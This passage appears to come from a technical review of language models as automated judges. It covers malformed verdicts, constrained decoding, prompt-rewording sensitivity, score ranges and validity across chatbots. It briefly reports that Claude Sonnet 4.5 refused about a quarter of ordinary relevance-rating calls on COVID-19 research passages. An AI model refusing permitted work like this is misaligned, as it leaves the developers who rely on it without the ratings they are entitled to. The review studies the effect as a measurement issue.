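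Message roles can also help. Chat models take their input as labelled messages, starting with a system message for standing instructions, followed by user and assistant messages. Developers can put the rating instructions in the system message and quote the whole rated conversation inside one user message. If the software instead passes the conversation as separate user and assistant messages, the judge is likely to continue the chat rather than rate it.

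Training a model to follow instructions (instruction tuning) also helps, as the Prague team noticed in 2023. Developers now rarely use a judge that hasn't been trained this way.

A more forgiving parser can recover scores from replies that give them in the wrong form. *SLMJury* (2026) searches for a verdict in six steps, looking first in a box, then in bold, then after a label such as "verdict:". The last step takes the final occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. Forgiving parsers can also misread replies. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the first version of the parser matched "CORRECT" inside "INCORRECT" and reported 190 correct answers out of 200 and none incorrect. Format adherence would have looked excellent, but the researchers caught the bug because the result was implausible for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

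Schema-constrained decoding prevents malformed replies instead of repairing them. The developer supplies a schema, a description of the permitted output. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{u\ \text{allowed}} p(u)$$

Even a strong judge may need a restricted output format. In a pilot study for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text verdicts were unreadable, so the main experiments used a schema that allowed only "A", "B" or "tie".

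However, restricting the output to digits can produce a valid score even when the judge was not about to give one. Suppose the gym's judge is about to continue the conversation instead. It gives words a total probability of 0.90 and the digits 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.01, 0.06 and 0.03. With only digits allowed, their total probability, Z, is 0.10, and the rescaled probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. A judge that was fully on task might produce the same probabilities. As with probability-weighted scores, the pipeline always gets a number, so the records don't show the failure. Where the provider exposes token probabilities, developers can log Z for each item and inspect the items where it is low.

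The guarantee can also fail silently. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested it with prompts that asked for output contradicting the schema. With one of Google's schema settings, all 20 replies followed the schema when the researchers sent requests one at a time, but none of the 20 did in batch mode. Another Google setting worked in both modes, as did the Anthropic and OpenAI settings they tried. Output that follows the schema can still contradict itself. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that a response failed the criterion and then entered "true" as the verdict.

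### Whether strict formats harm the judgement

Developers have worried since 2024 that requiring a model to answer in a fixed format makes its reasoning worse. Tam and colleagues reported that year that models answered less accurately when they had to reason inside JSON. The company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained runs also differed in other ways.

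*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose on maths, science and logic problems when the prompt requests a format such as JSON or XML, and how much more they lose when constrained decoding enforces it. Across six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call recovered most of the loss. Three of the four closed models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average from the request alone. Enforcement could still cause large losses, as when enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on the maths problems by 59.4 points.

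Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) go further in *Constrained Decoding* and argue that enforcement cannot do harm if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer all stay the same. In their proof, masking divides the probability of the correct answer by the Z of each step. No Z is greater than 1, so that probability stays the same or rises. In their experiments on eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding under the same prompt and format, with gains of up to 17.4%.

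The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer, but rating scales sometimes don't. If a conversation contains no request, for example, no relevance score is correct. A judge constrained to the schema must still give a score, even though it could report the problem in free text. The obvious remedy is to add a "cannot rate" option to the schema.

The other assumption, that the reasoning stays the same, probably explains most of the disagreement. A schema that allows only a digit also removes any reasoning the judge would have written first. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that accuracy recovered whenever models could reason freely before filling in the required fields, and that models with capacity to spare lost no accuracy even without that step. All these experiments used writing tasks or problems with right answers, not ratings, so applying them to judges is an inference.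 If the prompt asks for a bare digit, masking can't change which digit is most likely, because it scales all the digits' probabilities equally. If the judge needs to reason first, it is safer to let it reason freely, with enough tokens to finish, and then constrain only the score.

### Malformed output in 2026

The broadest recent count comes from Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, a benchmark built to test whether verdicts survive a rewording of the prompt. It recorded malformed replies for 25 judges on four tasks: whether a statement is true, how coherent a summary is on a scale of 1 to 5, which of two passages is more relevant to a query, and which of two responses is better. The judges answered in free text, and the parser was strict. In roughly three-quarters of the combinations of judge and task, at most 1% of replies were malformed. The table shows a few of the best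 and worst judges:

| Judge | Factuality | Coherence | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 9.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.8% | 0% | 22.4% | 43.2% (partial run) |

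Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably printed a digit for coherence, so its failures on the last two tasks were not a general inability to follow a format. The appendices partly explain the failures on relevance. The passages came from a collection of COVID-19 research, and Sonnet refused 249 of 1,000 calls (24.9%), while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the same prompts and Haiku refused none. Sonnet's other 751 calls produced 583 verdicts and 168 malformed replies, which gives the 22.4% malformed rate. Software that counted refusals as malformed would have reported 41.7% and led developers to treat the refusals as a formatting problem.

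Wording accounts for some of the rest. The judge received each item under two instructions, and 32.7% of Sonnet's replies were malformed under one set and 12.2% under the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that two of the relevance templates never say that the answer must be a single token. One ends its instruction with "Answer A or B", where another template has "Answer A or B only". But Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 gave no malformed replies to the same templates, so the loose wording caused trouble only for some judges.

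The benchmark counts a malformed reply as a disagreement between the two wordings and leaves refusals out. Because of missing verdicts, Sonnet's rate of agreement across wordings on relevance could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746. The researchers therefore do not treat that result as evidence about wording.

The 43.2% on preference is even weaker evidence. The team's API credit ran out after 44 of the 260 rows. Sonnet's recorded answer was "A" only 4.5% of the time, which the researchers attributed to parse failures rather than a preference for the second response.

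## Whether the score survives a rewording of the prompt

A judge can return a valid digit every time and still give scores that depend on the prompt's wording. Suppose the gym's developers replace "Rate the assistant's last reply on one quality only" with "Give the last reply a score for a single quality". The two instructions mean the same thing, so the scores should stay the same. Prompt sensitivity is how much the scores change after a rewording like this.

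Measuring the effect of a rewording takes care, because scores also vary when the prompt stays the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. The verdicts on some pairs were unanimous, but each judge had eight pairs on which more than a fifth of the verdicts dissented. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, and the order of the two answers varied at random, so position bias may account for some of the dissent. If a developer rewords a prompt like the one in this study, runs it once and sees one verdict in seven change, the new wording may have had no effect.

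### Rewording agreement minus repeat agreement

JudgeSense, the benchmark from Bellibatlu and colleagues, subtracts this noise. The judge receives each item four times, twice under one wording and twice under another. The measure is

$$\Delta = \text{rewording agreement} - \text{repeat agreement}$$

On the coherence task, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its score on 99.8% of items when the prompt was identical and on 79.2% when the wording changed, so Δ was −0.206.

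A small case shows how the subtraction can mislead. Suppose that on borderline replies the gym's judge leans towards 2 under one wording (60% for "2", 40% for "3") and towards 3 under the other (40% and 60%). At temperature 1, two runs of the same prompt agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Two runs under different wordings agree with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. At temperature zero the judge always prints 2 under the first wording and 3 under the second. If one reply in five is borderline and the judge never wavers on the rest, the totals are:

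| Setting | Repeat agreement | Rewording agreement | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 | −0.200 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.904 | 0.896 | −0.008 |

Rewording shifts the judge's probabilities by the same amount in both rows, but Δ is 25 times smaller at temperature 1 because random variation has already removed most of the agreement that rewording could have removed. Anyone who saw only the last column would think that rewording barely affects the noisy judge.

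In general, if the judge gives verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$ under one wording and $q_k$ under the other, then for a single item

$$\Delta = \sum_k p_k q_k - \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

This value can never be positive, and it is negative whenever the two wordings produce even slightly different probabilities. Some loss is therefore almost guaranteed, and the useful question is how large it is.

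Because of the noise problem, Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret Δ when repeat agreement is below 0.90, which excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash had a Δ of −0.002 on coherence, which seems to show near-perfect stability, but it gave conflicting answers on 37% of identical prompts. The rule is only a partial safeguard, since the noisy judge in the table above would pass it.

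The same thing happened when the researchers ran Haiku through an agent harness, software that sent it items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. Repeat agreement on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and rewording agreement fell from 0.792 to 0.560. Because repeat agreement fell further, Δ improved from −0.206 to −0.124 even though Haiku had become much less steady. A team should measure a judge in the software that will run it, and check repeat agreement before Δ.

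### What rewording cost 25 judges

JudgeSense has 880 items that already had human labels: 250 each for factuality, coherence and relevance, and 130 for preference. Each task has five prompt wordings, and each item comes with two of them. Two of the factuality wordings are "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." All but one of the judges ran at temperature zero.

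| Task | Judges with readable results | Mean Δ | Clearly beyond 0.02 after grouping by vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality (yes or no) | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference (A or B) | 20 | −0.045 | No |
| Relevance (A or B) | 24 | −0.034 | No |

A Δ of −0.181 means that rewording the prompt changes about 18 more scores in every hundred than resending it does.

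In the last column, the researchers treat a loss smaller than 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. They also grouped the judges by vendor, because seven of the 25 come from Alibaba. Models from one company share training data and methods, so similar results from them are weaker evidence than similar results from unrelated models. With the judges grouped, only coherence and factuality cleared the threshold, whereas all four tasks would have cleared it if every judge had counted as independent. Preference came close, with a p-value of 0.042 that roughly doubles after correction for running four tests. With a loss threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have cleared it.

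The averages also hide large differences between judges. On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332, while Mistral Medium lost only 0.086. Mistral Medium's repeat agreement was 0.978, high enough that noise could mask little of the effect of rewording. The choice of judge matters a good deal for a team that rates on a five-point scale.

Most of the extra loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. A judge with five possible answers has more ways to be inconsistent than a judge with two. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged 4 and 5 into "high" and 1 to 3 into "low", the mean loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, or from three times the loss on factuality to about 1.3 times. A different dividing line would have given a different figure. Most of the changes on the full scale seem to have been by a single point.

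A judge with only two labels can seem steadier than it is. If rewording the prompt lowers its probability of YES from 95% to 60%, it still outputs YES at temperature zero, so the recorded labels match. The small losses on relevance and preference could mean that judges are steady on those tasks or that two labels are too coarse to show the change.

This is the second version of JudgeSense. The researchers withdrew the first after reviewers found serious faults in it. The paper said its 75 items came from existing benchmarks, but they were written into the code. In every pair the correct answer came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. One factuality wording also asked whether a response contained errors, which reversed the meaning of YES, so a judge that answered both wordings correctly appeared to contradict itself. Every judge had almost the same rate of contradiction,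 which pointed to a fault in the test.

The first version concluded that the task matters more than the judge, based on three judges from Anthropic. The claim did not hold with 25 judges, so the researchers dropped it.

The results cover only English prompts and include no OpenAI judge. No independent person or model has checked that both instructions in each of the 40 pairs call for the same judgement. The instructions are also only a sentence or two long, so the results don't show whether a longer rating prompt, with a definition and a description of each score, would be more or less fragile.

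### Majority votes, fuller instructions and formats

Yagubyan provides a little evidence on OpenAI models. Two judges compared ten pairs of answers under two equivalent prompts, with 20 trials per prompt, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 judge-pair combinations. In the main experiment, 11 trials were enough on average for the majority to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time, so chance should explain no more than about two of the five changes. But 5 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 47%, so the result mainly shows that taking a majority over repeated trials does not remove the effect of wording.

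Can a better prompt make the judge steadier? Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, approached this with a method from educational testing. Item response theory uses students' answers to estimate both how able each student is and how well each exam question works. In their version, the rated texts take the place of the students. The exam questions are four variants of a rating prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each text $j$ has a hidden quality $\theta_j$, and the probability that prompt $p$ gives it a score of at least $k$ is

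$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\alpha_p$ measures how sharply the prompt separates better texts from worse ones, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a score of $k$ or more becomes more likely than not.

The fitted model gives two statistics. The first, $C_V$, measures how much the spread of hidden quality among texts with the same score varies across the four prompts. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between texts rather than estimation error. Choi and colleagues accept a $C_V$ below 0.10 and a marginal reliability above 0.7. Neither statistic uses human ratings, so a judge that consistently sorted texts by length could do well on both.

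None of the seven judges passed both tests on every criterion. On a set of rated dialogues, more detailed instructions generally lowered $C_V$ but barely changed marginal reliability. GPT-4o's $C_V$ for engagingness fell from 0.52 to 0.16, and its marginal reliability went from 0.72 to 0.69. Its scores changed less in response to typos and synonyms, but it was no better at telling the dialogues apart. Also asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some judges further, but it made GPT-4o-mini less steady on all five criteria.

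Changing the scale did improve discrimination. When the researchers replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one, marginal reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 to at least 0.90 for every judge on the three criteria they tried. Seven points brought no consistent further gain. Together with the coherence result from JudgeSense, this suggests that adding points to the scale lets a judge separate texts more finely but also makes a rewording more likely to change the score. The gym's developers might reasonably use two labels to flag bad replies and five points to rank chatbots.

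Larger changes to a prompt can have larger effects, but these don't carry over reliably from one judge to another. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), judges graded plans in which an AI agent calls a series of software tools. A program with access to the correct plan supplied the reference scores. When Qwen3-32B judged plans by Llama 3.3 70B, a structured prompt with instructions for each criterion brought its scores 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points closer to the reference than a free-form prompt did. When QwQ-32B judged a much weaker agent, SmolLM3-3B, the structured prompt's advantage was 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, and on hard tasks the free-form prompt did better by 0.8 points. Both the judge and the agent changed between the two comparisons, so we can't tell which caused the difference.

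A second experiment in AgentJudgeBench varied only the agent. Judges that weren't shown a reference plan were told to start from a score of 1 and mark down. Starting from 0.5 instead improved the judges' results on hard tasks by 5.6 points for the weakest agent, but by at most 1.0 for the three strongest. Temperature and step-by-step reasoning made a difference of at most 0.6 points. These results measure agreement with a reference, so they concern validity rather than stability.

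### The numbers on the scale

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether scores depend on the numerical range given in the prompt, which developers often treat as a detail they can convert afterwards. The study changed only the minimum and maximum score. It used 13 ranges, some ordinary (0 to 5, 0 to 100) and some deliberately odd (0.74 to 1.48), and converted all the scores to a 0-to-100 scale. On six benchmarks, 14.2% of GPT-5-mini's scores moved by more than 10 points from their values on the 0-to-5 range, and 5.7% moved by more than 20. Some of this may be ordinary variation between repeated runs, which temperature zero does not fully remove.

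The most striking failures apparently occurred because GPT-5-mini settled on a round number near the top of the range. On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave a score of 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. On a 0-to-100 scale, 7.0 converts to 80, whereas its most common score on the 0-to-5 range, 5, converts to 100. As a result, 81.5% of the scores on the 6.2-to-7.2 range differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0-to-100 range. On a range from 6 to 7, which is equally narrow but has a round maximum, 16.0% did.

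Scores can also shift between common ranges, not only with an unusual one such as 6.2 to 7.2. Moving from 0–5 to 0–10 shifted 20.0% of scores by more than 10 points on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and 4.8% on a set of maths problems. Across eight benchmarks, the effect was larger where judges had to assess quality (19.9% of scores on average) than where an answer was right or wrong (11.8%).

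Telling the judge what the maximum score means partly fixes the problem. When the prompt said to give the top score to a fully correct answer, the share of maths scores that changed fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on the 6.2-to-7.2 range. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

On the two benchmarks where Kim and colleagues compared eight systems, all six score ranges they tried produced the same ranking. Changing the range is riskier for a team that uses a fixed cutoff than for one that only ranks systems.

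### Whether larger judges are steadier

JudgeSense tested three sizes of Qwen3 and found no sign that a larger model avoids these problems. On relevance, the 8B, 14B and 32B models lost 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036, and no other task showed steady improvement with size. However, the smaller models were noisier, so fewer of their results were readable.

Choi and colleagues report the opposite, that larger models consistently did better on text, but their own table only partly supports this. Qwen3-235B was steadier than Qwen3-30B on all four criteria for summaries, but less steady on three of five criteria for a set of assistant replies, two of them by a wide margin (0.78 against 0.21 for coherence, 0.74 against 0.20 for verbosity). Kim and colleagues also found that larger models were usually less affected by the numerical range. Qwen3 was again the exception, with the 8B model affected least and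 the 32B model most. The three studies tested different kinds of change, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but a model's size alone is not a good reason to skip the test.

### The argument that prompt sensitivity is overstated

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity of language models comes from the way researchers score them. Developers train these models on many phrasings of the same tasks, so it would be odd if small changes in wording ruined their answers. But a new template can lead a model to write "the second option" instead of "B", and a rigid scoring program that looks for a letter then marks a correct answer wrong.

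One test covered seven models and six benchmarks, with twelve templates per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a language-model judge compared the answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A second judge from another company gave almost the same results, and human annotators largely agreed with the judge. On maths problems, where the conventional program could already recognise equivalent expressions, it was about as stable as the judge. This strongly supports the explanation that the instability came from the scoring, because it disappeared with a good scorer of either kind.

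If they are right, judges help reduce prompt sensitivity. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that the experiment compares ways of scoring a model and does not test the judge. The twelve templates changed the questions put to the models, while the judge's own instructions stayed the same. The judge was also given the correct answer, so it had to decide whether two answers matched. The gym's judge has no correct answer to consult when it rates a reply's relevance.

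The sceptics' explanation could still apply to JudgeSense, which counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement. It plausibly explains some of the lost agreement on relevance, where a few judges often broke the format. But it can't explain the loss on coherence, where rewording reduced agreement the most, because no judge had more than 0.8% malformed replies there.

Results on individual questions in the data from Hua and colleagues also varied more than the averages suggest. People checked a sample of answers to the same questions under all twelve templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was correct under some templates and incorrect under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, that figure was 48%. Average accuracy stayed level because gains on some questions offset losses on others. That is good enough for comparing average accuracy, but it doesn't help someone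 who needs the right verdict on a particular reply.

### Steady scores that people disagree with

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, as Qwen 3 8B was in the study by Norman and colleagues. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Their Pearson correlations with the average rating from nine people who rated the same responses were only 0.275 and 0.340.

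Llama was the steadier judge, but its scores were further from the human ratings. They were 23 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 for Qwen, and on mathematics they had almost no correlation with the human ratings (0.026).

The setting is extreme, since both judges are small and dated and the responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The human raters agreed with each other unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters, so noise in their ratings is unlikely to explain why the judges' scores differed from them. Adding a second judge would not have exposed the problem, because the two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.531, more strongly than either model's scores did with the human ratings.

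## Whether scores stay valid on conversations from other systems

A correlation with human ratings measures how well a judge did on one set of texts. Suppose people rate 50 replies from the gym's old chatbot, and the judge's relevance scores correlate with their ratings at 0.45. The gym then switches chatbots, and people rate 50 of the new replies. The correlation is now 0.20, even though the judge and the rating prompt haven't changed and the parser still reads every score.

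Part of a drop like this may be due to chance. The new replies may also be more similar in quality than the old ones, or fail in ways the judge doesn't detect. Or the people who rated them may have understood "relevance" differently.

### Small samples and the best of ten prompts

The usual way to put an interval around a correlation $r$ is to convert it to $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ on $n$ items. A correlation of 0.45 gives a z of 0.485, and on 50 items the standard error is 0.146. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.20 to 0.65. On 156 items, the number that the Prague team rated in 2023, it is about 0.32 to 0.57. Getting within 0.05 either way takes nearly 1,000 items. (The intervals are slightly wider for Spearman correlations, and wider again if many of the turns come from the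 same conversations.)

The drop from 0.45 to 0.20 on the gym's chatbot is only weak evidence of a problem. Even if the prompt worked equally well on both chatbots, two samples of 50 would differ by at least this much about one time in six.

Choosing the best of several prompts biases its measured correlation upward. Suppose the developers write ten prompts, each with a true correlation of 0.45, and test each one on its own 50 replies. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard error of Fisher's z with 50 replies is 0.146. The winning prompt's z is therefore about 0.485 + 1.54 × 0.146 = 0.709, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.61. On the next batch of replies, the correlation will fall back to about 0.45, even if those replies come from the old chatbot.

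In practice developers test all ten prompts on the same replies, and this makes the effect smaller. If the replies happen to be easy to rate, all ten correlations go up together, and only the errors that differ between prompts can put one of them ahead. If the errors of any two prompts correlate at $\rho$, the winner's expected value is

$$z_{\text{best}} \approx 0.485 + 1.54 \times 0.146 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

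When $\rho$ is 0.75, the winner's lead halves, and its apparent correlation is 0.53 instead of 0.61. Ten light rewordings of one template probably have even more similar errors. But the prompts still share the luck of the sample, so if the 50 replies were easy to rate, every prompt looks better than it is.

### Replies of similar quality

Suppose the judge's score is a reply's true relevance plus a random error. If true relevance has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$ and the error has one of $\sigma_e$, the correlation between score and relevance is

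$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

In this example, the judge's error is 1 for both chatbots. If the old chatbot's replies ranged from awful to excellent, with a $\sigma_q$ of 1, the correlation is 0.71. If the new chatbot's replies are nearly all decent, with a $\sigma_q$ of 0.3, the correlation is 0.29. The correlation is lower because the new chatbot's replies differ much less in quality, while the judge's errors are the same size.

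Newer chatbots seem to produce this kind of narrow spread. In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) had GPT-4 rate more than 120,000 chat turns written by GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 rated about 81% of them high quality.

The way evaluators pick their sample has the same effect. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), which tests models on vague questions about images, checked its judge on 250 responses, 50 from each fifth of the score range, and found a correlation of 0.82 with people's scores. If the scores in ordinary use had half that spread, the same judge would have a correlation of about 0.58, assuming its errors are equally large across the scale. Sampling evenly is a sensible way to check every part of the scale, but the resulting correlation may not hold for ordinary traffic.

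### New kinds of fault

A judge can also be good at finding the faults of one generation of chatbots and poor at finding the next generation's. Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie looked for faults in 100 of the GPT-3.5 dialogues and compared them with an earlier analysis of chatbots from before 2022. A reply can have more than one fault:

| Fault | Chatbots from before 2022 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 48% | 0% |
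| Lacks common sense | 28% | 12% |
| Contradicts or ignores the conversation | 15% | 14% |
| Repeats itself | 7% | 8% |
| Not fluent | 1% | 0% |
| No fault | 47% | 71% |

A judge that noticed only irrelevance would have caught about nine in ten of the older chatbots' faulty replies, and none of GPT-3.5's.

The judges of the time had trouble with the faults that remained. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, asked three experts to rate 100 of these dialogues. The experts found no fluency problems but judged 12 dialogues incoherent. GPT-4, given the same guidelines, flagged six as incoherent and was right about two. In one that it missed, a speaker plans to move back to their home country, then assures their partner that "it's not like we're moving to different countries." GPT-4 gave this dialogue 5 out of 5, and the experts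 gave it 2.

Two out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 5% to 45%, so the study shows a weakness but doesn't measure it precisely. On overall quality, the best combination of prompt and model reached a correlation of 0.38. One of the prompts was originally reported to reach 0.71 on dialogues from older chatbots, but with a different judge model, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the new chatbot.

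*SODA-EVAL* allows a better comparison, because it has results for the same judges on three sources. These are Spearman correlations for the overall quality of a reply:

| Judge | FED (older chatbots) | DSTC10 Topical-Chat (older chatbots) | SODA-EVAL (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Most of the fall in the figures happens between the first two columns, which both contain older chatbots. Other features of a dataset, such as its guidelines or its raters, can evidently matter as much as the age of the chatbot. This weakens Mendonça and colleagues' interpretation of the low figures in the last column as a sign that stronger chatbots are harder to evaluate. The last column also measures agreement with GPT-4, which supplied the labels, and GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.73 on a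 sample of 100.

Fine-tuning on SODA-EVAL helped mostly on SODA-EVAL itself. Phi-3-mini's correlation doubled to 0.59 there but rose by only 0.04 on FED and 0.02 on DSTC10, and Llama 3 8B got worse on FED.

A judge with a high average correlation can still miss a particular fault. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) tested 30 models as judges on 12 dialogue datasets. They also added known faults to good replies and checked whether each judge lowered its score by more than a set amount. ChatGPT had the highest average correlation on single replies, 0.554, but it marked down only 10% of the replies altered to contradict the conversation. Tulu-13B, a small open model with an average correlation of 0.444, marked down 52%. Tulu-13B might well be the better judge for a chatbot whose main fault is contradicting itself.

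All of these judges are now dated. The much stronger ones in MEDAL had trouble mainly with replies that lacked empathy or common sense, so newer judges still have trouble, but with different faults.

### Labels that mean something else

Human ratings from two sources can differ even if the replies are equally good. The 12 datasets that Zhang and colleagues used had different scales. FED, for instance, uses a scale of 0 to 1 for a dialogue's consistency, 1 to 5 for its overall quality and 1 to 3 for most other qualities. These differences affect a rank correlation only when evaluators pool several datasets, as in the 2023 competition.

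Agreement between the human raters varied too, from about 0.3 on one dataset to above 0.7 on others. Low agreement limits how well any judge's scores can correlate with the ratings. Suppose a dataset averages the ratings of three people, and any two of them correlate at 0.3. The reliability of the average is then (3 × 0.3)/(1 + 2 × 0.3) = 0.56, so even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only √0.56, or 0.75. If any two people correlate at 0.7, the limit is 0.94. A judge whose scores correlate with true quality at 0.6 would correlate with the average rating at 0.45 on the first dataset and 0.56 on the second.

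Two groups of raters can also each agree among themselves but mean different things by the same word. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to fill in missing human ratings. On FED, which had a full set of human ratings, they ranked the judges once by agreement with GPT-4 and once by agreement with people. The two rankings correlated at 0.97 for the overall quality of a reply but at 0.55 for specificity. GPT-4 probably applied a different standard for specificity than people did. Noise in the human ratings is an unlikely explanation, because people agreed well with each other about specificity.

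(The paper's main results average over datasets and mix human labels with GPT-4's, so they don't show how much a given judge varied from one source to the next.)

Writing the new definition into the prompt does not reliably fix this for safety judgements. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges altered safety policies, for example one under which sexual content was acceptable. The judges mostly kept applying their existing standard of what was unsafe. They did use new facts, and the average F1 score rose by 0.06 when the prompt explained slang or events more recent than the judge's training.

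Alloula and colleagues argue that a judge learns from the prompt where it has no strong prior. If that holds outside safety, the gym could teach its judge what a membership "freeze" is. It might be harder to teach the judge an unusual definition of relevance, such as one that gives full marks to any reply that sends the customer to the front desk.

### Ranking systems and ranking replies

As the Prague team's results showed, a correlation over several chatbots can hide how badly a judge ranks each one's replies. To see how far this can go, take three replies from chatbot A and three from chatbot B. People rank A's replies 1, 2 and 3, from the worst up, and B's 4, 5 and 6. The table shows how three imaginary judges would do, with tied replies sharing the average rank:

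| Judge | Ranks for A's replies | Ranks for B's replies | Pooled Spearman | Spearman within each chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every reply from a chatbot the same score | 2, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 0.88 | Undefined |
| Reverses the order within each chatbot | 3, 2, 1 | 6, 5, 4 | 0.54 | −1 |
| Orders each chatbot's replies correctly but prefers A | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | −0.54 | 1 |

The first judge has a pooled correlation of about 0.88, even though its scores give no information about which of a chatbot's replies are better. The second still has a respectable pooled correlation of 0.54, even though it ranks each chatbot's replies in reverse order.

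A team that only wants to know which chatbot is better can use the first two judges but not the third. Errors on single replies largely cancel out in a chatbot's average if the judge isn't biased towards one of the chatbots. But a large test set can contain very few chatbots, and a judge that guessed would rank three chatbots correctly one time in six, however many replies it scored.

A team that wants to find bad replies, or to filter training data from a single chatbot, needs the correlation within that chatbot. Suppose the gym keeps the half of its replies with the highest scores. If scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the share of kept replies that really belong in the better half is

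$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

For the Prague team's judge, the pooled correlation for appropriateness (0.488) suggests that 66% of the kept replies would be good. The correlation on ChatGPT's turns alone (0.122) suggests 54%, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance.

If the team uses a fixed cutoff, getting the order right isn't enough either. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compared 54 judges on question answering, found that a high correlation with people did not guarantee that a judge agreed with them as closely as people agree with each other.

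*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) supports the distinction between ranking systems and judging single replies. Zhang used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge six models' replies to 400 harmful requests under 12 judge prompts. The model rankings were similar across prompts, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, and DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under every prompt. However, the share of its replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Models of similar safety also changed places. When Zhang resampled the requests, at least two prompts gave different orders for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 84% of the resamples.

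### Judges that learned from older models' answers

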